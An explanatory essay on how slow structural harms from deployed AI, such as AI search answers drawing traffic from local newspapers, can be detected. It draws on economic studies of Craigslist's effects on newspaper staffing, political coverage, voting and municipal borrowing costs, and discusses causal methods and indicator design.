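# Detecting slow structural harms from deployed AI

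## What a slow structural harm is and when it counts as a harm

A structural harm is damage that a technology does by changing markets or incentives, which can happen without malfunction or misuse. It is slow when the damage comes years after the technology is released. AI governance researchers took up the idea around 2019 to complement the study of faulty systems and malicious users.

One such path runs through local news. Someone types a question into a search engine, which writes an answer at the top of the page using facts from a newspaper's site. The reader doesn't need to click, so the site loses a visit and the small sum an advertiser would have paid to appear there. Although every answer is correct, the paper eventually loses enough visits that it cuts a reporter who covered the town council. The council now meets with no outsiders present, and some years later it does something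 expensive that a reporter would have noticed.

Bell, a city of 40,000 in Los Angeles County, suggests how expensive a lack of local reporting can be. According to *The Beat Goes On* in Nieman Reports, the Los Angeles Times found in 2010 that the city manager was making close to $800,000 a year and four part-time council members close to $100,000 each, largely for serving on boards that never met. The salaries were in the public record, but the chain of community papers that covered Bell and 14 other places had a single reporter for all of them, who had not attended a Bell council meeting for 17 years. In a 2010 interview carried by the public broadcaster WVIA, a Los Angeles Times journalist recalled going to every council meeting in Anaheim ten years earlier, and knew of no colleague who still did that outside Los Angeles itself. LAist reported that the county's district attorney named the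 lack of a local newspaper as a factor in cases like Bell's. Meanwhile, residents' property tax rate for pensions had risen from about 0.19 percent in 2007 to 0.28 percent.

Bell is evidence only about the end of the path. The community reporter's absence began in 1993, seventeen years before 2010 and before Google or the classified-ads site Craigslist existed, so the internet can't have caused it.

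### Accident, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI risk have often divided dangers into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the "last step in a causal chain". Whether the question is which engineer should have taken more care or who had access to the system, the assumption is that one agent could have averted much of the harm by acting better. The structural perspective is for situations where changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before 1914, whose interlocking schedules, working as designed, pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still argue over how much the railways contributed to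 the war, so the example is better as an illustration than as proof. Among AI's possible structural effects, they list monopolistic markets and the displacement of labour.

The search engine fits this description fairly well. If one company stopped providing written answers, many of its users would presumably switch to a rival or a chatbot, and the newspaper would regain few of its lost visits.

The boundary between structural harms and other harms is not always clear, though. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian whom it had detected in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an over-sensitive one would have made the car look worse than competitors' cars. The crash was an accident, but competition was also a structural cause. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, conclude that structure is mainly a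 perspective on any risk and only loosely a category of risks, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) finds structural underpinnings in most AI risks and sorts them into three groups. Some begin with pressures that precede the AI, as when a firm rushes out an untested model to stay ahead of a rival. Others begin with the AI system, as when recommendation algorithms shift what people believe. The rest are feedback loops. The newspaper path begins with the system, and it could become a loop if papers with fewer reporters publish less that is worth a visit. But Kilian's definition also includes arms races and nuclear deterrence, which makes it more useful for reminding people to look for structural harms than for measuring them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* more practically divides risks into misuse, malfunctions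 and "systemic risks" from widespread deployment, and warns that the three overlap.

Calling a harm structural leaves open whether anyone is to blame. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post uses a scale from law that runs from intent down through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. A company that has read the publishers' complaints and carried on has moved some way up that scale, even if its product never failed.

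### The six links

The newspaper path has six links, which can also describe a loss of work. The right-hand column below is conjecture, especially in the lower rows.

| Link | Local news | Entry-level work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | A search engine writes its own answers | A company sells an AI coding assistant |
| Changed behaviour | Readers stop clicking through | Managers give it the tasks beginners used to do |
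| Lost revenue or work | Advertising income falls | Firms hire fewer beginners |
| Lost institutional capacity | The paper cuts its council reporter | Ten years on, a public agency cannot find experienced engineers |
| Weaker public function | Nobody watches the council | The agency's benefits system goes unrepaired |
| Public outcome | Officials overpay themselves and taxes rise | Payments reach people late |

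Institutional capacity means the staff, money and skill an institution needs to do its public job. It is a separate link because an institution can lose revenue for some time without losing capacity. For example, a newspaper's owners may accept lower profits, or its editor may keep council coverage and drop the restaurant column.

Effects will often shrink as they pass along a causal chain. Suppose visits to a newspaper's site fall by 40 percent, and each later link passes on half of the change before it (an invented fraction). Revenue then falls by 20 percent, capacity by 10 and coverage by 5, and the public outcome worsens by 2.5 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in a town's finances. Effects can also grow along the chain. A newspaper that can no longer pay its printing bill closes, and coverage drops to nothing in a week. So a modest change early in the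 chain may do almost no damage for years and then a great deal. A safety evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release, examines the first link but not the later effects on the newspaper.

### When lost custom is a harm

If the search engine does take the newspaper's readers, many economists would call that normal competition. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it, and economists divide externalities into two kinds. A technological externality affects other people's wellbeing or output directly, as a factory's smoke does. A pecuniary externality affects them only through prices or lost business. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, an essay on a libertarian advocacy site, gives the examples of a new Burger King in town that cuts into McDonald's profits, though McDonald's can still make as many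 burgers as before, and of self-checkout machines that lower cashiers' wages.

If a rival forces a newspaper to cut the price of a thousand small ads by ten dollars each, the paper loses $10,000 and its advertisers keep $10,000. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) sets out the conditions under which such gains and losses cancel: firms and consumers take prices as given, supply equals demand, and prices reflect true costs. People also adjust what they buy and make when prices move, but for a small price change these adjustments matter very little, because people who were already making their best choice neither gain nor lose much by shifting slightly.

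Greenwald and Stiglitz then argue that these conditions fail in practically every real economy. They imagine a government that imposes a small tax and compensates every household for its effects, and they ask whether any money is left over. The effects that work only through prices cancel out, leaving the tax's effect on things that affect people or firms in other ways, such as pollution or the average quality of goods that buyers cannot inspect. If the tax changes any of these, some tax or subsidy can make everyone better off, unless these changes happen to offset one another. The honesty of a county board looks like one of these things, since it affects residents without being sold to them and may well rise and fall with a newspaper's advertising income.

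The gains and losses from price changes may also fail to cancel out when people can't insure against a risk. In *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) modeled a simple economy with two goods and two equally likely futures, in which nobody can insure against the worse one. The market gives each person an expected utility of 1.2091, but each would get 1.2106 if everyone chose somewhat riskier production. Lee and Zeckhauser note that nobody insures people's earning abilities, so the result is relevant to a cashier or a junior copywriter. But the gain is tiny, and in the paper's second example everyone does better by taking less risk. The theory shows that price effects can do real damage, but it gives no general reason to expect the damage to be large.

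The same dispute continues over AI and jobs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that labour substitution "is not itself an externality", but lists ways mass displacement could spill over, such as by shrinking the payroll taxes that fund public services. Two models are designed to estimate the size of such spillovers.

In *Too fast to adjust* (2026), displaced workers share a limited capacity for adjustment, so each one makes adjustment harder for the others. One additional worker displaced at the peak costs 2.51 years of average earnings, of which 1.22 come from that worker's own transition and 1.29 from the effects on others. The cost to others rises to 1.85 years if the capacity is halved and falls to 0.31 if it is doubled.

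*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines how layoffs reduce customer spending. Laid-off workers spend less, which lowers sales for every firm in the sector. Let *s* be what a firm saves by automating one task, *ℓ* the spending the sector loses when the worker is laid off, and *N* the number of equal firms. The automating firm keeps all of *s* but bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost sales. If each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate *k*, the firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its work, while a share of (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* would maximize the firms' combined profits. In the paper's illustrative example, AI costs 30 percent of a wage, so *s* is 0.70 of a wage, and 35 percent of each lost wage disappears from the sector's sales, so *ℓ* is 0.35. With these values and very many firms, the firms automate twice as much as would maximize their combined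 profits. Workers and owners both end up poorer, so the harm is not just a transfer between them.

These are chosen parameters, and the simplest version of the layoff model assumes that wages are fixed and that owners spend nothing in the sector (extensions relax both assumptions). The two models give a coherent account of how a lost job could harm people other than the one who lost it, but neither measures how much of this is happening.

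James Hamilton, a Stanford economist who wrote *Democracy's Detectives*, told the economics publication ProMarket that newspapers once drew 80 percent of their revenue from advertising and 20 percent from subscriptions. Advertisers wanted readers' attention, and the money they spent on it also paid for reporters. Reporting is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of a fact leaves no less of it for others and a seller cannot keep it from people who have not paid.

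CJR's *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting* (2017), another interview with Hamilton, discusses a 2008 series on North Carolina's probation system that took the News & Observer six months and $216,500 to report. The newspaper found that 580 people on probation had been convicted of killing someone between 2000 and 2008. Hamilton estimates that each dollar spent on the series produced $287 in net policy benefits in the first full year of the resulting reforms, or about $62 million in total. Only six percent of the state's households paid for the printed paper. When such a paper loses an advertiser, the lost advertising is a pecuniary matter, but if the paper can then no longer afford a series like this one, that is a real loss, mostly to people who never bought the paper.

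Hamilton chose a highly successful example. Slightly more than one percent of the 12,000 prize entries he analysed led to a new law, and those entries are presumably better than average work. Ordinary council coverage probably produces much less benefit per dollar, or at least much less measurable benefit.

The loss of local reporting is just as large for residents whether or not anyone had promised to fund it. A search company can fairly say that it never made such a promise, and that neither did the car dealers who used to advertise. That matters when deciding who should pay, and governments can fund local reporting more directly, as the United States did with cheap postage for newspapers.

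This suggests that lost business becomes a structural harm when a public function has weakened, nobody else is making up the difference or could soon do so, and the users' gain from the product that took the income away is too small to compensate for the loss.

Southern Illinois seems to pass the test. A surge of newspaper closures in 2026 left five counties there with essentially no local journalism in an election year, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). The lost function is reporting on county boards and candidates, which nobody local now performs in those counties. Replacement does happen in other places. Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026) mentions new outlets in its title, but the number of US counties without a local news source still rose by 26 in a year, to 238. Residents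 gained free listings and quick answers from the online services that compete with newspapers, but not an account of what the county board decided. A strict comparison would need numbers for both the gains and the losses, and nobody has them for these five counties. Passing the test also doesn't show that AI caused the closures.

A lifestyle website's loss of visitors to AI would not count as a slow structural harm. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) describes several such sites that McClatchy, the owner of 29 American daily papers, has launched with AI-generated articles and sponsored content. The McClatchy subsidiary behind them also sells rosemary oil for the scalp. Suppose AI answers about tents and hair oil took half of these sites' visitors. McClatchy would lose money and somebody might lose a job, but no public function would weaken,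 plenty of other sites give the same advice, and users would get it faster. The case is like the earlier example of Burger King and McDonald's. The loss would count as a harm if hair oil sales were funding reporters, but executives had little to say about local news at a company-wide meeting in November 2026.

### What would have happened anyway

McClatchy also shows how hard it is to identify a cause. Executives told staff at that meeting that unique visitors had fallen by 39 percent and paid digital subscribers by 17 percent in a year. In September the company had laid off more than 90 journalists. AI search may not account for all of this. Keierleber also mentions heavy debts, changing reader habits, and aggressive cost-cutting since a hedge fund bought the company in 2020. A person close to the decision told The New York Times that the layoffs were about business performance and not about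 AI. That may mean only that AI did not take over the journalists' work, which leaves open whether AI answers had reduced the traffic the business depended on.

To work out how much of a change AI caused, researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI product. If McClatchy would have lost 30 percent of its visitors anyway, AI accounts for nine of the 39 percentage points, but if it would have lost none, AI accounts for all 39. Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, so they look for a stand-in.

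Difference-in-differences is a common way to find one. It compares the change in a group that the product affected with the change over the same period in a group that it did not. In an example with invented figures, a search engine adds AI answers in one country but not in another.

| News sites in | Daily visits before | Daily visits after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country with AI answers | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
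| Country without | 800 | 720 | −80 |

The second country's sites lost 80 visits for reasons other than AI answers. If the first country's sites also lost 80 visits for those reasons, AI answers account for the other 220. If both countries' sites instead lost the same 10 percent, that is 100 visits in the first country, and AI answers account for 200. The method always assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the product. Researchers check whether they did so in earlier months. If they did, that is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that they would have done so in the month of the launch. For example, an election might have ended in the first country that month, and people there might have stopped reading the news.

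A staggered launch, in which a product reaches different places at different times, helps rule out coincidences like this. If the AI answers arrive in one country in May, another in October and a third the following March, any other cause would have to produce a similar change in each country at those times. Countries still waiting for the product serve as the comparison for those that already have it. Countries that got it early make a poor comparison for later ones, because the effect there may still be growing. Craigslist opened city by city, which let economists study its effect on newspapers. The design is weaker if the company launches first in places where news reading was already declining. Experimenters can avoid that problem by choosing which users see a product, as in trials of AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google places on many search results pages.

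All of these methods compare people or places that have the product with others that do not, so they can miss the market-wide effect, meaning the effect once everyone has the product and firms, workers and users have adapted. For example, publishers may lay off staff and put up paywalls when everyone sees AI answers, but they won't do so because a few thousand volunteers see them.

In an extreme example, the model in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, all firms sell at one price and split the market equally. When one firm automates and its former workers stop spending, its revenue and its rivals' revenue fall by the same amount. An economist comparing these changes would find no difference between the firms, even though the sector as a whole had lost sales. Comparing whole regions or industries would reveal some of that loss, but there are far fewer regions than firms, which makes it harder to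 tell an effect from chance.

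## How lost advertising weakened newspapers and local politics

American newspapers earned $19.6 billion in 2000 from classified ads, the short paid notices that offer a job, a flat or a used car, and $10.0 billion in 2008, according to industry association figures reported by MediaPost. In 2000, classifieds made up about 40 percent of newspapers' advertising income and brought in more than the $11 billion that readers paid for their copies. Total advertising income fell from $49 billion in 2000 to $26 billion in 2010. By 2020, daily newspapers' revenue was 80 percent below its 2000 level after inflation, according to Cho's *Stop the Presses?*, a report for the US Congress.

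Over the same decade Craigslist, a website where most ads are free, spread from San Francisco to hundreds of other places in the United States. Newspapers also lost classified ads to the auction site eBay and the jobs site Monster, and display ads (the larger ones that businesses run beside the news) to Google and Facebook, and a recession began at the end of 2007. Craigslist's effects are the easiest to separate from the rest because it opened in different places at different times. Economists have traced them from the price of a classified ad to the results of congressional elections, and their work is probably the most complete record of a slow structural harm.

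### The price of a small ad

Craigslist began in 1995 as an email list and served only the San Francisco Bay Area until 2000. It opened sites in nine more US cities that year, four in each of the next two years and 14 in 2003. It chose the cities based on users' requests. By 2008 it covered 331 locations.

*Does Online Search Crowd Out Traditional Search and Improve Matching Efficiency?* (Kroft and Pope, 2008) compared metropolitan areas where Craigslist grew quickly between 2005 and 2007 with areas where it grew slowly. In the average area, Craigslist reduced newspaper job ads by about 10 percent. The ad counts came from the Help-Wanted Index, which the Conference Board, a business research group, compiled from newspapers. Economists used the index to measure job vacancies, and until the end of 2003 it closely matched a direct survey of employers. From the middle of 2004 the index fell while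 the surveyed vacancies rose, so an economist who relied on the index would have wrongly concluded that hiring was slumping. Kroft and Pope attribute about a fifth of the gap between the two measures to Craigslist.

Seamans and Zhu (2010), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, studied newspapers' prices before and after Craigslist arrived. They compared newspapers that had a classified ads manager, which they assumed relied more on classified income, with those that did not. Seamans gives later estimates in *New Research Looks at Craigslist’s Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*. At newspapers with a manager, classified ad rates fell by 20.7 percent, display ad rates by 3.1 percent and circulation by 4.4 percent, while subscription prices rose by 3.3 percent.

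A newspaper that loses classified advertisers to Craigslist has a reason to charge its readers more. It had been keeping its subscription price low to attract readers whom it could sell to advertisers, and each reader is now worth less. Seamans and Zhu explain this with a small model. Let *m* and *n* be the numbers of potential classified and display advertisers, and let *p* be the subscription price, on a scale where nobody subscribes at a price of 1. If the paper sets the most profitable ad rates, each reader brings in *m*/4 from classifieds and *n*/4 from display ads on top of *p*. The most profitable subscription price is then 1/2 − (*m* + *n*)/8. If *m* and *n* are both 1, the price is 0.25 and three-quarters of potential readers subscribe. If Craigslist then takes every classified advertiser, *m* drops to 0, the price rises to 0.375, and the share who subscribe falls to 62.5 percent.

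### Fewer editors and less politics

Changes in prices and circulation do not by themselves amount to a public harm. Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, also studied the damage inside newsrooms. They digitised printed yearbooks that list staff by name and job title at more than 1,500 daily newspapers between 1995 and 2010, and combined them with article texts, reader surveys and election results. Craigslist did not enter the home markets of 45 percent of these papers in that period, so those papers could serve as a comparison group.

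Djourelova and colleagues tested whether Craigslist had gone first to places where newspapers were already failing by checking what predicted the year it arrived. Larger populations and more internet providers were predictors, and together they explain 37 percent of the variation. Once the economists accounted for these, a newspaper's circulation and staff numbers did not predict when Craigslist arrived. Craigslist is also unlikely to have picked its cities by studying the local press, since a Delaware judge found in 2010 that it made no great effort to maximise its profits or watch its competitors.

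Djourelova and colleagues also compared papers that had a classified-ads manager in 2000 with papers that did not. In a sample of 262 papers, those with a manager ran about 35 percent more pages of classifieds than similar papers without one. If lost classified income caused the decline, papers with a manager should suffer more when Craigslist arrives, whereas faster internet connections or changing tastes should hurt both kinds of paper.

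In simplified form, the equation for staff is

jobs = β × Craigslist + γ × Craigslist × reliant + paper + year + local conditions

"Craigslist" is 1 once the site has opened in the paper's county and 0 before, and "reliant" is 1 if the paper had a classifieds manager. The "paper" term removes lasting differences between newspapers, and the "year" term removes anything that happened to all of them at once. In one version of the estimate, β is 0.3 of a job, which is indistinguishable from zero, and γ is −3.0. So papers that didn't rely on classifieds had no measurable job losses, and reliant papers did worse by three jobs, or 14 percent of the roughly 21 jobs the average paper listed. Averaged across all papers, the loss was about 1.2 jobs, or 6 percent. The yearbooks appear to list mainly managers and editors, so the cuts among ordinary reporters could have been larger or smaller.

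The table gives the main results of the 2021 version for reliant papers, or for the places they served, relative to the others.

| Measure | Change after Craigslist arrived |
| --- | --- |
| Jobs listed in the yearbook | −14% |
| Editors for politics, government or city news | about −24% |
| Sports editors | no significant change |
| Articles naming the state's members of Congress or candidates | about −30% |
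| Coverage of councils, mayors and boards | about −5%, weak evidence |
| Circulation per resident | −4% |
| Split-ticket voting | −13% |
| Number of newspapers in the county | no significant change |

A typical paper that relied on classified ads lost a seventh of its listed jobs but about a quarter of its politics editors, while sports was largely spared. Classified ads had been paying for in-depth political coverage. Martin, one of the three economists, told Stanford's business school that this coverage cost much more to produce than sports or entertainment and did not attract especially many readers (Butts, 2025, *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*).

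Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025), the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, confirms that reliant papers cut staff, including politics editors. Butts reports that, in this version, mentions of candidates in local congressional races fell by 12 percent on average. That figure covers newspapers in general, whereas the 30 percent in the 2021 version is the additional fall at reliant papers, so the two don't contradict each other. The average effect in the 2021 version was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

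The 2021 and final versions of the study are harder to reconcile on national politics. In the 2021 version, the economists found no drop in mentions of the president and party leaders, and suggested that papers could still get such stories from news agencies. Butts describes similar declines in the final study for local, state and national politicians, largest before primary elections. If so, the loss extended beyond local accountability, and news agencies made up for less of it than the economists first thought.

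The table's weakest result for coverage is for local government, the one closest to the missing reporter in Bell. Articles about councils, mayors and boards became only slightly rarer, and chance could fairly easily produce a difference of that size. The case for harm depends much more on the results for Congress.

### Readers and voters

Circulation fell in both sets of studies, but their explanations differ. In Seamans and Zhu's model, it fell because subscription prices rose. Djourelova and colleagues found no rise in subscription prices. They used a survey of about 100,000 people, conducted before most of Craigslist's expansion, to predict who would read general news and who would read classifieds. Readership then fell among the people likely to read the news, and predicted interest in classifieds made no detectable difference. That suggests people stopped reading because the paper had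 less news in it.

The later study has better data on this point. It covers every year from 1995 to 2010 and groups newspapers by whether they had a classifieds manager before Craigslist's main expansion. Seamans and Zhu grouped them by whether they had one in each year, which is riskier because Craigslist might have led a newspaper to dismiss its manager.

Readers do not appear to have replaced the lost coverage with news from elsewhere. In the surveys, Djourelova and colleagues found no significant increase in the use of national newspapers, television, radio or online news. Web browsing records also showed no increase in visits to 100 news sites.

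The last link is voting. Voters who know something about the local candidates have more reason to split their ticket, which means supporting different parties for different offices. Djourelova and colleagues measured split-ticket voting indirectly, as the gap in each county between the Republican share of the presidential vote and the Republican share of the House or Senate vote. A county that gives the Republican 55 percent for president and 48 percent for senator has a gap of seven points. The average gap was 11 points, and it shrank by an additional 1.4 points in places with reliant papers.

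Candidates far from the centre also did better there. The probability that at least one of them reached a House general election rose by seven percentage points, and their share of the vote rose by nearly six points. The definition of "extreme" is broad, covering anyone whose donors placed them outside the middle half of House candidates in 2000. Half of that year's candidates therefore qualified, and 74 percent of the observed races had at least one such candidate.

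Overpaying a city manager is plainly a harm, but these two outcomes are better read as signs that voters knew less about the candidates. A well-informed voter may want the same party in every office, and some voters prefer candidates far from the centre.

The evidence is also weaker for the later steps. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and researchers usually want an estimate to be at least twice its standard error. The estimated effect on jobs is about five times its standard error, compared with 2.6 times for mentions of congressional politicians and about 2.3 times for split tickets and extreme candidates. Each estimate measures the effect of Craigslist's arrival, so none directly tests whether less coverage changed votes. The economists infer that from the order of events and from the fact that the same places were affected at each step.

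Other research makes the inference more plausible. *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (Darr, Hitt and Dunaway, 2018) compared communities that had lost a newspaper with similar ones that had not, and found less split-ticket voting after a closure. The political scientists Hall and Lim found that extreme candidates do worse where newspapers cover campaigns more. Jianing Li and Michael Wagner recently found that people who lost their local paper turned to more partisan sources and away from mainstream national news, according to the Issaquah Reporter's *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed* (2026).

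Trussler, in *Get Information or Get in Formation*, found that the spread of broadband also reduced split-ticket voting. Craigslist tended to arrive early where internet access was good, so a careless comparison could have attributed broadband's effects to Craigslist. Djourelova and colleagues adjusted for the number of internet providers and compared papers that relied heavily on classified ads with others, and they still found that Craigslist reduced split-ticket voting.

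### Newspapers that shrank but stayed open

Craigslist had no significant effect on the number of newspapers in a county, even where papers relied heavily on classifieds, and it did not change the number of pages in an average issue. But the remaining editors filled those pages with less political coverage. Someone who tracked the health of the press by counting closures or pages would have missed this decline.

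This is a reason to treat figures such as Medill's count of 238 counties without a local news source as a late and partial measure. They miss papers that still publish daily but no longer cover their member of Congress.

The result is limited because the yearbooks cover only daily papers and stop in 2010, so a newspaper that cut its staff in 2006 and closed in 2013 counts as a survivor. Also, "no significant change" means only that the data could not distinguish the effect from zero, so some papers may still have closed because of Craigslist.

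Djourelova and colleagues initially describe Craigslist as having no significant effect on turnout in presidential or House elections. Their detailed results include some evidence that turnout fell in presidential elections where newspapers relied on classifieds, and a smaller, insignificant fall in House elections. They call this suggestive but not conclusive. One explanation they offer is that the people who stopped reading were older, richer and better educated than average, and such people usually vote anyway. If so, turnout would be a poor warning sign of this kind of harm, even if measured carefully.

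### What Craigslist's users gained

In the final version of *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, Seamans and Zhu estimate that Craigslist saved people who placed classified ads $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007, in year-2000 dollars. Kroft and Pope found that it also lowered the share of rental homes standing empty by 1.2 percentage points, or 11 percent, in the average metropolitan area. They calculate that landlords who advertised on the site found a tenant about three weeks sooner. Vacancies among homes for sale, which people seldom advertised there, showed no such fall. This makes it more likely that Craigslist caused the drop in rental vacancies. The site had no measurable effect on unemployment.

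Much of the $5 billion was one side's gain and another's loss, so the figure is not society's net gain. The clearer gains are that homes filled sooner and people placed ads they would not have placed at the old prices. But people also lost political coverage. No one has estimated the value of that coverage in money, and the surveys found no sign that newspaper readers replaced it. Even so, Craigslist quite possibly did more good than harm overall.

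The estimate also gives a rough idea of how much of the newspapers' decline Craigslist explains. Five billion dollars over eight years averages about $0.6 billion a year. The Week's headline, *Craigslist took nearly $1 billion a year away from dying newspapers*, gives a higher figure. Both are small compared with the fall in annual classified income, which by 2008 was $9.6 billion below its 2000 level. Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, told The New York Times after the estimates appeared, "I'm still waiting to see any hard evidence for cause-and-effect." There was already good evidence by then that Craigslist hurt newspapers, but there still isn't good evidence that it was the main cause of their decline.

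### When a newspaper closes

Studies of newspaper closures come closer to estimating the financial cost of lost reporting. Local governments borrow by selling bonds, and investors demand more interest from governments they trust less. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2018) used bond data from 1999 to 2015 to compare counties where a newspaper had closed with similar counties where none had. Interest rates were 0.05 percentage points higher after a closure, and 0.1 percentage points higher on revenue bonds, which a government repays from the income of a particular project, such as a toll road. The effect was strongest in counties with few newspapers.

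The final version, *Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020), puts the increase at 5 to 11 basis points, or an additional $650,000 per bond issue. Ten basis points on a $65 million loan, for example, cost $65,000 a year, or $650,000 over ten years. After a closure, governments were also more likely to refinance debt on expensive terms, and their deficits and wages were higher. Bell's salaries would be an extreme example of these higher wages. Companies may be affected too. Cho notes research in which publicly traded firms also pay more to borrow when no daily paper monitors them.

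Economic trouble could both close a county's newspaper and damage its credit. Gao and colleagues therefore checked neighbouring counties with similar economies and healthier news coverage, where borrowing costs did not rise, according to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*. Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for local journalism, also describes a second test that used Craigslist's arrival as an instrument, which is something that changes the suspected cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If Craigslist closes papers and has no other connection with municipal bonds, a rise in interest rates after it arrives must come from the closures.

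That second test does not fit easily with the finding by Djourelova and colleagues that Craigslist weakened newspapers without significantly reducing their number. If investors also worry when a paper stops covering politics, then some of the rise in interest rates comes from papers that stayed open, and the test attributes too much to closures. The studies may disagree about whether Craigslist closed papers at all partly because the bond data run five years longer. In any case, the comparison with neighbouring counties does not depend on Craigslist. Lost reporting seems to cost taxpayers money, but it is less clear how much of that cost begins before a paper closes.

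### How long the evidence took

People suspected early on that Craigslist was hurting newspapers. In December 2006, *Forbes* ran an article about it titled "Newspaper Killer." Causal evidence took longer, and researchers found it roughly in the order of the chain of effects.

| Date | Evidence | Years since the 2000 expansion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2008 | Kroft and Pope: fewer job ads in newspapers | 8 |
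| September 2010 | Seamans and Zhu: lower ad prices and circulation | 10 |
| 2013–14 | Academic journals publish both studies | 13–14 |
| May 2021 | Djourelova and colleagues: staff, coverage, readers and votes | 21 |
| 2025 | The *Review of Economic Studies* publishes the full chain | 25 |

Newspapers' annual advertising income had already fallen by almost half when Seamans and Zhu circulated the first version of their paper. If a government had waited for a published causal study before helping local news, most of the classified advertising money would have been gone by then. Waiting for evidence about elections would have taken at least another seven years.

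Some of this delay was avoidable. Staff numbers began to fall soon after Craigslist arrived in a county, and the gap widened over the next four years. The yearbooks that recorded the cuts came out annually. Craigslist had reached 115 locations by 2005, so an economist with the yearbooks and a reason to look could perhaps have detected the loss of editors by 2007 or 2008. The data in the 2021 study end in 2010, and it took another eleven years for researchers to notice the question, type in the yearbooks, and do the analysis.

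Research funding can't shorten the wait between elections. The split-ticket measure requires a presidential election, and there were only three between 2000 and 2010. Researchers who started on time would still have needed most of the decade to learn anything about votes.

### When a product arrives everywhere at once

A large AI product lacks much of what made Craigslist possible to study. Craigslist took 15 years to spread and competed with newspapers for one kind of income. An AI search feature or chatbot can reach a whole country in weeks, and it may affect newspapers in several ways at once.

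The speed matters because the "year" term in the equation removes whatever happens to every newspaper at once. Seamans and Zhu relied on this to separate Craigslist's effects from those of eBay and Monster, which had served the whole United States from the start. If an AI product launches nationally, the year term will likewise remove the part of its effect that all papers share. If, with invented numbers, papers reliant on search traffic lose ten jobs each because of the product and other papers lose seven, the year term removes the seven and the study reports a loss of three.

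Kroft and Pope faced a mild form of this problem, because most of the metropolitan areas they studied had Craigslist by 2007. They compared areas by how much people used it. Heavy use might itself reflect a busy job market, so they also predicted the growth of job and housing ads from the number of personal ads, which they took as a sign of Craigslist's general popularity in a city. An AI study could similarly predict how often people in a region ask a chatbot about the news from how often they ask it for recipes. This would still measure only the difference between heavy and light users, and people who like new technology may have been leaving their newspapers anyway.

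It is harder to find an AI product that affects newspapers as narrowly as Craigslist did. Craigslist carried no news, so it could hardly draw readers away by informing them. AI answers can inform readers, and they may come from the same technology that a newspaper uses to write its weather reports. If the newspaper then cuts editors, the cause could be lost visits, cheaper production or both. Grouping newspapers by how much they rely on search traffic would help isolate the effect of lost visits, but would do little to isolate the effect of cheaper production.

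The later links seem more likely to carry over. A publisher who has lost income still has to decide what to cut, and political reporting is still expensive. But the percentages from the 2000s may not apply. Many newspapers have already laid off the editors whose jobs Craigslist's arrival would have threatened, and a paper that now depends on subscribers may protect its political coverage because they subscribed for it.

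Djourelova and colleagues could sort newspapers by their reliance on classifieds because a yearbook from 2000 happened to list which newspapers had a classifieds manager. To study AI answers the same way, researchers would need to know what share of each newspaper's visits came from search before those answers appeared.

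## Choosing indicators and getting the data

Most slow harms begin before anyone is looking for them, so detecting them depends heavily on which data people routinely collect and who gets to see it. For example, a researcher who wants to know how many of a newspaper's readers came from search in 2023 has to rely on what somebody recorded that year.

An indicator is a number tracked as a sign of something harder to observe. A leading indicator changes before the harm does, and a lagging indicator changes after it. If the harm is that nobody watches the county board, search traffic to the local paper's website should be a leading indicator and the county's borrowing costs a lagging one.

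### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator moves early and is close to the public function at stake, but it is hard to get both. For example, a drop in visits to newspaper websites gives an early warning, but often a false one, because a newspaper can lose visits and still keep its council reporter. Tracking coverage itself produces fewer false warnings, but it may take years to distinguish a small fall from ordinary variation.

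The best compromise is probably an indicator from the middle of the chain, where the institution decides what to cut. The number of politics editors, which Djourelova and colleagues used, is a good example because those editors do much of the work the public would miss.

An indicator should also be hard to game. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, applies to AI the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they are being assessed start to work towards the measure and neglect the goal behind it. Suppose a state gives newspapers grants according to how many articles they publish about local government. A publisher could have a language model write up the minutes of every meeting, and the count would rise without a reporter attending any of them. Attendance would be harder to fake, since the clerk could check, but a publisher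 could send an intern who writes nothing. The essay recommends using several measures that constrain one another. Here that might mean counting both the meetings attended and the stories containing something that isn't in the minutes.

The indicators also have to measure the same thing from year to year. New technology makes this difficult because it can damage the indicator as well as the institution, as online job ads did to the Help-Wanted Index.

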